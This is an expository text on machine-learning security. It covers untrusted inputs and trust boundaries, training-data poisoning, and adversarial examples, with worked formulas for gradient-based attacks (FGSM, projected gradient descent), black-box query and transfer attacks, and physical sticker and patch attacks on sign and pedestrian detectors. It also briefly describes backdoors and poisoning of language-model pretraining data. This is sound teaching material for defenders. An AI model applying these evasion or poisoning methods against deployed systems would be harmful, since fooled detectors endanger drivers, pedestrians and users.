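# Treating all inputs as untrusted: poisoned training data, adversarial examples and data-set quality

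## Untrusted inputs and learned classifiers

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Data enters it in training, when an algorithm adjusts the program to fit a collection of examples, and again in use, when the finished program takes in new data and returns an answer. Spam filters, malware detectors, chatbots and the vision systems of self-driving cars all work this way. At both stages, some of the data usually comes from strangers, a few of whom may benefit from the system's mistakes. Spammers, for example, want filters to let their messages through, and malware authors want detectors to miss their programs.

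Security engineers have an old rule that data of this kind should be treated as untrusted by default. An *untrusted input* is data that is not allowed to control a system's behaviour until there is evidence that it should. People know fairly well how to follow this rule in ordinary software, even if they often don't, but it is much harder to follow in learned systems.

### Trust boundaries and validation

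When a guest types an arrival date into a hotel's booking page, the hotel controls the server that receives the date but not the guest's browser, and anyone can bypass the browser by writing a program that sends messages straight to the server. A *trust boundary* is the point where data from a party one does not control enters a system one does control. *CWE-501*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes is trustworthy on the other. Validation is the check that lets data cross. In the entry's example of a mistake, a program copies a username from a web request into the session, where it stores facts about the current visitor, before confirming that the visitor has logged in. Nothing breaks immediately, but checked and unchecked data are now stored together, and a programmer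 will eventually lose track of which is which.

Mozilla's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, separates syntactic checks from semantic ones. A syntactic check tests the format, so "next Tuesday" fails if the form requires a day, a month and a year. A semantic check tests whether the content is within bounds. It rejects 31 February, which has the right format but doesn't exist, and a booking whose departure date is before its arrival date, even if both dates are valid. The server has to run these checks because an attacker can bypass any that run in the web page.

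How a programmer writes the check also matters. Mozilla's guide gives two JavaScript tests of whether a number lies between 0 and 10. The first accepts values from 0 to 10 and rejects everything else, while the second rejects values below 0 or above 10 and accepts everything else. The tests agree on numbers, but in JavaScript a comparison between a number and a word such as "banana" is always false, so "banana" fails the first test and passes the second. MITRE's *CWE-20*, the catalogue's entry on input validation, recommends more generally assuming that all input is malicious, accepting only what strictly conforms to a specification, and not relying on a list of bad inputs, which will probably omit at least one.

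Even good validation has a limit in ordinary software. O'Reilly is a valid surname, but its apostrophe also closes a piece of text in SQL, the language of database queries. Inspecting the surname won't reveal a fault, so the solution is to keep data separate from commands when building the query.

These habits rest on older principles. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight of them for shared computers. The principles came from experience, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and in tests of many systems, users had always managed to get information they weren't authorized to have. Three of the eight matter most here.

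The first is *fail-safe defaults*, which means basing decisions on permission, so that the starting state is no access. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes design mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a faulty mechanism that excludes people tends to admit someone who should stay out, which nobody notices in normal use. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and it requires a reliable way to identify where each request came from. It also means being wary of remembered results, because a check that passed last month may no longer hold. *Least privilege* gives each program and each user only the access that the task needs. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit afterwards,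 but it does not prevent the mistake.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for the rule that all data should be treated as untrusted, because distrust by default does little good if some data enters unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review but may be sound.

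The principles dealt with who may read or change stored information and did not address whether the information is right. To apply them to the data that a learned system consumes, we have to treat influence over the system as the privilege being granted. Training examples and documents that a chatbot reads both have some of that influence.

### What "untrusted" means

"Untrusted" describes the evidence a system's owner has about some data, not whether the data is good or bad. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) distinguishes three properties that ordinary talk conflates: whether data has changed without authorisation, whether it is correct about the world, and whether its source is trustworthy. A digital signature can settle the first and identify the signer, but it can't show whether the signer was right.

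Untrusted data can be true. Suppose someone without an account corrects a library's opening hours on a public map, and the new hours are accurate. The map's owner has no evidence of that yet, so the record stays untrusted until somebody checks it.

Data can also be authentic but wrong. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own security reviews, describes a company that trains a model on oil-futures data from a well-known website. An attacker later breaks into the website and alters the figures. The data still comes from the expected source, so it passes a check of origin.

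Hostile data can be well formed. In another example from Marshall and colleagues, an attacker submits legitimate antivirus software to a malware-reporting service so that a detector trained on the reports will learn to block it. Every field of the report can be correctly formatted. Malformed data can also be an innocent mistake, as when a guest types 31 April into a booking form.

Data stays untrusted until there is evidence to support it, which can be an inspection, agreement with an independent source, or good *provenance* (a record of where the data came from and who has changed it). How much evidence is enough depends on the use. An unconfirmed map entry may be good enough to display but not to route an ambulance. Microsoft advises starting from the assumption that training data and its supplier are already compromised.

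### Learning a classifier from examples

A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance "spam" or "ordinary". In supervised learning, the kind that matters most here, the raw material is a set of examples, each an input x with a label y that gives its class. A *loss* function ℓ scores how badly a prediction misses the label: it is small when the prediction is good and grows as the prediction gets worse. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, state the task compactly. From a family F of candidate functions, choose the one with the smallest total loss on the training set:

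f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Gradient descent is the usual way to search for that minimum. The candidate functions differ only in the values of their parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The algorithm starts from arbitrary values, computes the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the total loss, takes a step in that direction and repeats.

A simple spam filter might compute the probability that a message is spam as 1/(1 + e^−(wx + b)), where x is the number of links in the message and the parameters w and b both start at zero. At first, every message gets a probability of one half. The training set has two messages: one with four links, labelled spam, and one with a single link, labelled ordinary. The loss for each message is minus the logarithm of the probability that the filter gives to the correct label. Each message contributes (p − y)·x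 to the slope of the loss for w, where p is the filter's probability of spam and y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The spam message contributes −2 and the ordinary one +0.5, so the slope is −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.15. The total loss falls from 1.39 to 1.21, although the filter becomes slightly worse on the ordinary message. After many more steps it classifies both correctly, and its *decision boundary*, the point where it switches from "ordinary" to "spam", settles at 2.5 links. With two measurements per message the boundary would be a line, and for photographs it is a surface in a space of many thousands of dimensions. A large neural network has billions of parameters, but the training procedure is essentially the same.

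The sum doesn't include who supplied each example. If someone adds a third message with eight links and the label "ordinary", the slope for w becomes +2.5. The first step then lowers w to −0.25, and the final filter treats links as a sign that a message is ordinary. One stranger can do this alone when there are only three examples. A single example has far less effect in a training set of millions, and experiments are needed to find out how many an attacker would have to add.

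A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new inputs. As Barreno and colleagues note, a lookup table that stores every training example has zero training loss but is useless for anything new. Generalizing from old data to new relies on the assumption that training examples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Under this assumption, the average error on a large sample of fresh examples is close to the expected error on future inputs, so engineers hold some examples back from training and report the share that the classifier gets right, called its *clean accuracy*.

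An attacker who picks the data breaks the assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. A spam filter's clean accuracy of 98 percent is measured on random draws from ordinary mail, so it does not guarantee the right result for any particular message. A spammer who finds one message that the filter lets through can send it a million times, and the filter's accuracy on that traffic is zero. In training, the attacker chooses the distribution of the malicious examples, which need not be independent, and can tailor them to the learning algorithm, the legitimate examples and one another. Gradient descent still correctly minimises the loss on the training set, but that set no longer represents the inputs that the classifier will meet.

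Language models fit the same description. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next, so it is in effect a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. In *pretraining*, gradient descent fits the model to an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the open web, with the token that actually follows as the label. Nobody labels the text by hand, so whoever writes a web page supplies both the example and the label. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, using much smaller sets of written example answers, human ratings, and tasks whose results a program can check. In use, the model may take in emails, files and web pages along with its user's request as one sequence of tokens, which is the mixing of trusted and untrusted data that MITRE lists as a weakness.

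### Why validation stops at form

Validation needs a specification of acceptable input. For a date, someone can write one. People turn to classifiers precisely where nobody can.

An image classifier that accepts photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, receives each input as a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. A validator can check the count and the range, but ordinary photographs, photographs altered to fool the classifier and random static all pass. To do better, the validator would have to identify the pictures that the classifier will get wrong, and a test that could do that would largely make the classifier unnecessary. For ordinary software, MITRE recommends describing the acceptable inputs as a formal language and building a recogniser for it. This works for file formats, but no grammar is known for "pictures of a stop sign".

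A classifier must also return one of its classes, whatever the input. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a medical insurer whose model sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of someone whose only complaint is short sight, the model will still return one of the three. People then expect a correct answer about an input that nobody vouched for. Papernot adds that this would happen even if the model had learned its training distribution perfectly.

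In training data, a validator can confirm that a label is one of the permitted classes but not that it is correct. Marshall and colleagues' checklist makes a similar distinction. One question is whether the team has defined a well-formed input for its model, which an engineer can answer in an afternoon. Another is how the team would handle "properly formatted but overtly biased data".

Validation is still useful. An input of the wrong size can crash the program around the model, and rules can catch some errors of meaning: a patient's temperature of 370 degrees is a misplaced decimal point. But the fail-safe default has to rest on something other than a specification. For a model in use, Papernot suggests withholding the answer when the model's confidence is low, but concedes that an attacker will probably adapt to the threshold. For a model that keeps learning, Papernot suggests fitting a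 candidate on each new batch of data, comparing it with the current model on held-out examples, and discarding both candidate and batch if performance shifts too much. An attacker can still get through by shifting the model gradually. Both proposals make attacks harder, but they give weaker protection than the date check.

### Two points of entry

Because validation is not conclusive, a defender has to reason about particular attackers. A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Barreno and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary for threat models of learned systems. They used a network intrusion detector as their running example and sorted attacks along three axes.

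The influence axis corresponds to the point of entry. A *causative* attack alters the training process through the training data. An *exploratory* attack targets the finished system instead, by probing it or studying it offline. Later authors mostly use other terms. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* applied the term "poisoning" to causative attacks, and "evasion" is now the common name for getting an input past a trained model.

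The second axis, specificity, is a continuum from *targeted* to *indiscriminate* attacks. A targeted attacker cares about one input or a few, such as a particular piece of malware that must get through, while an indiscriminate attacker would accept any error of the desired type.

The third is the kind of security violation. An *integrity* attack makes the detector pass something harmful as normal. An *availability* attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable, and its administrators may switch it off. A spammer can mount an availability attack by getting a filter to bin large amounts of legitimate mail, and may find this more useful than getting one spam message through.

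The scheme has held up well, but two cases don't fit it neatly. A *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present, needs both points of entry, because the attacker plants it through training data and triggers it with an input in use. In an online learner, a system that learns continuously, the two points merge because inputs become training data. Barreno and colleagues anticipated this problem. An online learner is designed to change, so an attacker has the chance to steer the change, and gradual steering may be difficult to detect.

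They also worked out one such attack exactly. Their toy detector classes network traffic as normal if it falls inside a sphere of fixed radius around the average of past traffic, and it retrains only on traffic that fell inside. The attacker wants an intrusion that lies well outside the sphere to count as normal. The best strategy is to repeatedly place a point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion, and let the detector retrain each time. If the attacker's points are the only data, the first moves the centre by a whole radius, the second by half a radius, the third by a third of a radius, and so on, so eleven points move the sphere three radii.

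The attack takes far more malicious points when the training set already contains honest data. With N initial honest points, moving the sphere by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) malicious ones. For a thousand honest points, that is about 1,700 to move it one radius and 19,000 to move it three. The calculation leaves out new honest traffic in each round, which should raise these numbers further. The detector trained only on points that looked normal, but this check rejected none of the attacker's points, so it increased the number the attack needed without preventing it.

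Barreno and colleagues concluded that as an attacker gains more control over the data, the learner's best strategy is to ignore whatever might be tainted. They also acknowledged that the less new data can influence a learner, the less it can learn from the untainted data. A web form loses only one booking when it rejects a doubtful date. Rejecting all doubtful data is riskier for a classifier because it might have nothing left to learn from.

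Barreno and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm is public, as is usual in security. They observe that each time a system replies "Request denied", it helps an outsider map the decision boundary. An attacker with no idea what sort of boundary to expect might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes.

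## What an adversarial example is and how one is found

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has chosen so that a trained model gets it wrong, although its true class is unchanged. The attacker manipulates only the input to the finished system, not the training data. A spam message that reaches the inbox because its author swapped a few words is an adversarial example. So is a photograph that a classifier labels "ostrich" after someone has imperceptibly altered its pixels.

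Most researchers work with a narrower version that fits in a formula. Take an input x that a classifier f correctly assigns to class y. The attacker adds a change δ, which is a list of numbers as long as x itself. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if its true class is still y and

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change that the threat model allows, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The most common measure of size, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Two other measures are ℓ₂, the straight-line distance, and ℓ₀, the count of numbers that changed.

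No program can reliably check the condition on the true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) expresses the condition with a hypothetical oracle that returns the correct class of any input, or "none" for an input that belongs to no class. Because researchers have no such oracle, they pick a budget small enough that they expect no permitted change to alter the true class, and then leave the condition out of the calculation.

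*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every change within the budget. Written with E for the average over test examples, it is

1 − E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

The term in square brackets equals 1 if any permitted change causes an error and 0 otherwise. Making no change is always permitted, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 test images right and an attack finds adversarial examples for 60 of those 95. Its robust accuracy is at most 35 percent. The true figure may be lower, because nobody can try every permitted change and a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 35 images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every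 case.

### Noise, accidents and meaningless images

Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples and compared them with noise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible, yet 51 percent were still classified correctly. Changes computed against a particular network, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

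Classifiers also make mistakes that nobody engineered. They misclassify some ordinary photographs of stop signs, and they misclassify more under *distribution shift*, when the inputs in use differ from the training data, for example because it has snowed. Gilmer and colleagues mention signs that blow over in the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them. An adversarial example differs from these in that an attacker chose the input, which need not look unusual. If an attacker searches thousands of unaltered photographs for one that the classifier gets wrong, and submits it, that photograph is an adversarial example in the broad sense. It doesn't fit the formula, which starts from an input that the classifier gets right.

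A meaningless image doesn't meet the definition of an adversarial example, even if a classifier labels it with great confidence, because it has no true class to preserve. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. For 98 percent of them, it assigned some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those answers was 93 percent. An attacker can also choose which class a classifier assigns to noise. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes adjusting random noise until object-recognition networks assigned it to a chosen class with about 99.99 percent confidence, though the images remained unrecognisable.

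### A linear example

Arithmetic shows why a chosen change is much stronger than noise. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and picks a class according to whether the score is above or below zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker may move each number by 8/255, or about 0.031.

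Moving one number shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003, which is negligible. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every number with a positive weight and lower every number with a negative one. All 3,072 shifts then point the same way, and the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, which is about 0.96. (In a real image, some pixels are already fully dark or bright and can't move further, so the attacker would get slightly less.)

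If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the shifts cancel. The variances of independent shifts add up, so the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number. Here it is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Matching the signs therefore moves the score about 55 times as far (√3,072 ≈ 55). If the image's score is 0.5 away from the decision boundary, the attacker can cross it with a little over half of the budget, while a random change using the full budget would cross it only if the total shift were almost 29 standard deviations from its mean.

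The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the matched change shifts the score by εmn, although no single input moves by more than ε. They propose that deep networks have adversarial examples for the same reason.

### From spam filters to gradients

Early spam filters were often linear classifiers that took words as input instead of pixels. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described how spammers could defeat such filters, for instance by adding words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005, Lowd and Meek studied how an attacker could query a filter to find small changes that would get a message past it.

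A nonlinear classifier has no fixed list of weights to match, but at any given input it has a *gradient*, the slope of its score with respect to each number in the input. For small changes, the gradient can be used in place of the weights. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the gradient in small steps until the classifier scored the input as legitimate, moving the input back within the budget whenever a step exceeded it. They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which worked by counting about 100 keywords in each file. Removing an embedded object can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless files, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks were harder to evade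 at first, because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary and gave the attack almost no slope to follow. They became much easier to evade when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew each file towards typical legitimate ones.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks for recognising images. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every image they tried. The search was slow, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method*:

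x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss ℓ for the correct label. The attacker then holds the network's parameters fixed and computes the slope of the loss for each number in the image, written ∇ₓℓ. Training uses almost the same computation, but finds the slope for each parameter with the data held fixed. The attacker keeps only the signs of the slopes and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the link-counting spam filter, the slope for the input is (p − y)·w. This is negative for a spam message (y = 1) and a positive w, so removing links raises the loss. The same computation works for many thousands of inputs, where the right changes are less obvious.

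On a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method is exactly the matched-sign attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda, altered to fool a deep network called GoogLeNet. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3 percent. The budget was 0.007. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), an ordinary 8-bit PNG file can't store a change that small. An attacker would have to give the pixel values directly to the network.

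One step works well if the slopes at x hold across the whole budget, but in a deep network they change along the way. *Projected gradient descent* takes many small steps instead:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ), y)))

The attack starts from a random point within the budget, computes the signs of the slopes there and takes a step of size α. The projection Π then moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. The attacker recomputes the slopes at the new point and repeats the procedure a fixed number of times, and often runs the whole attack again from other starting points. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, with three random starts, and kept the worst result for each image.

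Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attacks and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It classified 87.3 percent of the unaltered test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1 percent under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0 percent under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8 percent under twenty. The 56.1 percent figure therefore overstated the network's robustness.

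To test whether a cleverer attack could push the figure much lower still, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that rare, isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist. Evaluators now often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of several different attacks.

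### Attacks without the model's parameters

Both methods need the gradient, which an attacker can compute directly only with a copy of the model, and many attackers don't have one. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes between attackers who know the whole model, those who can submit inputs and read a score, and those who can submit inputs but get back only a yes or no.

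An attacker who can see the model's scores can use them to estimate the gradient by changing one number in the image at a time and recording how the score changes. This takes about 3,072 queries per step for a small colour image, unless the attacker finds a shortcut. An attacker who sees only labels commonly starts from an image that the model already puts in the desired class and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the label. The attack in *Guessing Smart* (2018) needed 346 queries to make Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, describe a picture of a person as a bear. It used only the labels, although the service also displayed confidence scores. The alteration was visible but, according to the paper, small enough to fool an unsuspecting person.

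An attacker can even avoid querying the target by building a substitute model, computing adversarial examples against it and sending them to the target. This works because inputs that fool one model often fool another, a property called *transfer*. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had learned from, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. They labelled the 100 files by querying the target, but using the true labels gave similar results.

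A transferred attack is usually weaker than a direct one, and small changes transfer worst. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial examples that fooled the first network every time raised the second network's error rate to only 5.9 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the second network's error rate rose to 43 percent, while noise of the new size still caused only 2.7 percent. This may help explain why *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016), which used the smallest changes that would cause an error, found relatively little transfer between networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

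### A turtle, a rifle and four cars

An attacker who alters an image file controls every pixel value the classifier receives. When the attacker alters a physical object instead, the camera's angle and distance, the lighting and the printer's inaccurate colours also affect the image, often enough to make a finely tuned change fail. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues included these effects in the search. Their program rendered a virtual object from many random viewpoints, with random lighting, camera noise and printing errors. It adjusted the colours on the object's surface to raise the average probability of the wrong class over all these views, while a penalty kept the object looking much as before.

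They 3D-printed a turtle this way, with "rifle" as the randomly chosen target, and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier, a standard ImageNet network, labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and "turtle" in 2. It classified an ordinary printed turtle correctly every time. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. The experiment covered only two objects, and the attack relied on full access to the classifier, including its parameters, but it showed that an adversarial example can still work when the viewpoint changes.

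Commercial products are harder to fool than laboratory classifiers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a stop sign produced the intended wrong label in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt that attack and two others, using public models as substitutes for the cars' own to compute the stickers. They then drove four recent commercial car models past the altered signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers when an attack computed on one model was tested on another.

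Part of the reason may be that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car might detect it. Making the car detect a fake sign is easier, because one success is enough. Most published tests attack a detector on its own, without this memory. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), for instance, reports high success rates for a 24-centimetre printed patch that hides people from detectors, with 20 trials at each distance and angle.

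### Where the definition strains

The formula for robust accuracy assumes that no change within the budget alters the true class, but for some published budgets this is false. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A classifier that still outputs "3" is now wrong, but it is scored as right because the formula uses the original label. They then examined a network with a *certificate*, a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction. For 87 percent of MNIST test images, the proof guaranteed the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. When they altered digits by hand within that budget, people gave 88 percent of the results a new label. The network's label matched the human label on only 12 percent of these altered images. The proof was valid, but the budget was large enough to allow changes to the true class. Mądry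 and colleagues point out that at budgets above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always put inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, so one could classify any input by finding its nearest labelled example.

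Conversely, some changes are large by the formula's measure but look natural. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its numbers considerably, but a person would hardly notice. Gilmer and colleagues also describe pirates who stream a boxing match and crop the picture to get past a copyright detector. Viewers can see the cropping but don't mind. The cropped video is an adversarial example in the broad sense, because the attacker chose it and it still shows the match. Robust accuracy within a small ℓ∞ budget doesn't measure how well a detector handles such cropping. A defender can replace the budget with a list of permitted transformations, such as shifts and crops, but has to think of them first. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign may also knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

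A spammer who writes a message from scratch has no original x, so there is no δ to measure. The message is still an adversarial example in the broad sense if it is spam and the filter delivers it. The spammer's only constraint is that the message must carry the advertisement, just as malware must still do its harm. A realistic threat model has to describe that constraint directly. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and they could not find a compelling case.

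## Why adversarial examples exist

A network can classify 95 percent of new photographs correctly and still fail on nearly all of them after changes too small to see. Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered this in deep networks, suggested that errors might be spread through the space of images like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that this comparison doesn't explain why training would produce a classifier with errors spread this way. Researchers have since proposed at least five explanations but have not agreed on one.

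### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to near-linear behaviour in neural networks. In a linear classifier, thousands of tiny input changes add up to a large change in the score if each has the same sign as the weight it is multiplied by. Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but engineers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. A small change to the input should therefore affect a deep network's scores much as it would affect a linear classifier's.

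If this is right, a single step along the signs of the gradient should fool a deep network. In one test, such a step with a budget of 0.25 raised a network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4 percent. Adversarial examples should also fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets, since any change roughly aligned with the gradient should work. And they should transfer between models, because models that learn from similar data end up with similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples against a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The figure was 54.3 percent for a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that is confident only near patterns it has stored. An attack still made that model misclassify 55.4 percent of digits,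 but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent.

Newer measurements support the prediction about broad regions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 photographs from CIFAR-10 and looked for the shortest change that altered each one's predicted label. They then looked for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions, and also tested random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets.

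Tanay and Griffin object that the argument from many dimensions is incomplete. Adding pixels increases the effect of the attack, but it can also increase the classifier's score on the unaltered image. If both grow in proportion, the attacker gains nothing from the extra pixels. Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of pixels by about 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99 percent of the test digits took changes that were equally visible at both sizes.

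They also built a classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100-by-100-pixel image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Changing its answer required lightening or darkening the right half so much that a person would have changed their answer too. High dimension and linearity together are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

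Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the decision boundary has tilted, so it lies too close to the data. Suppose each image has two measurements, a and b. In one class a is 1, in the other it is −1, and b is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of a + kb gets every image right, whatever k is. If k is 0, the boundary is a distance of 1 from each image. If k is 10, the distance is 1/√101, or about 0.1, and an attacker can cross the boundary mostly by changing b. No test on ordinary images would reveal the problem, because b never varies in them. Real photographs vary very little in many directions, so the boundary can tilt along those directions with little effect on accuracy. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) also uses a two-dimensional example, where high dimension can't be the cause of adversarial examples.

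In experiments with linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin found that *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights during training, controlled the tilt of the decision boundary. A strong penalty moved the boundary towards the one that assigns each image to the class whose average image is nearer, while a weak penalty left the classifier vulnerable to strong adversarial examples.

The two accounts of linear classifiers are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest. The distance from an image x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, where w is the vector of weights and ‖w‖ is its length. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that small adversarial changes are possible when the score |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. This tends to happen in high dimensions if the image and the weights are largely unrelated. Tilting the boundary also causes it, by adding weight in directions where the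 data hardly vary. It does not happen with enlarged digits because neighbouring pixels repeat one another, so the score grows with the number of pixels.

The linear explanation is harder to apply to deep networks. If they were nearly linear across the whole perturbation budget, a one-step attack would work as well as projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, but projected gradient descent does noticeably better. Paiton and colleagues found that *adversarial training*, which fits a network to attacked images, moves the boundary away from the data and makes it flatter. A flat boundary isn't the same as a linear score, but the result fits poorly with the expectation that robust networks are more strongly curved.

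### Patterns that people don't use

Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that it does so because the changes carry real information about the label. Photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people don't notice. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns alongside visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then alter the patterns without visibly changing the photograph.

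Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

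A useful feature that fails the second test is *non-robust*.

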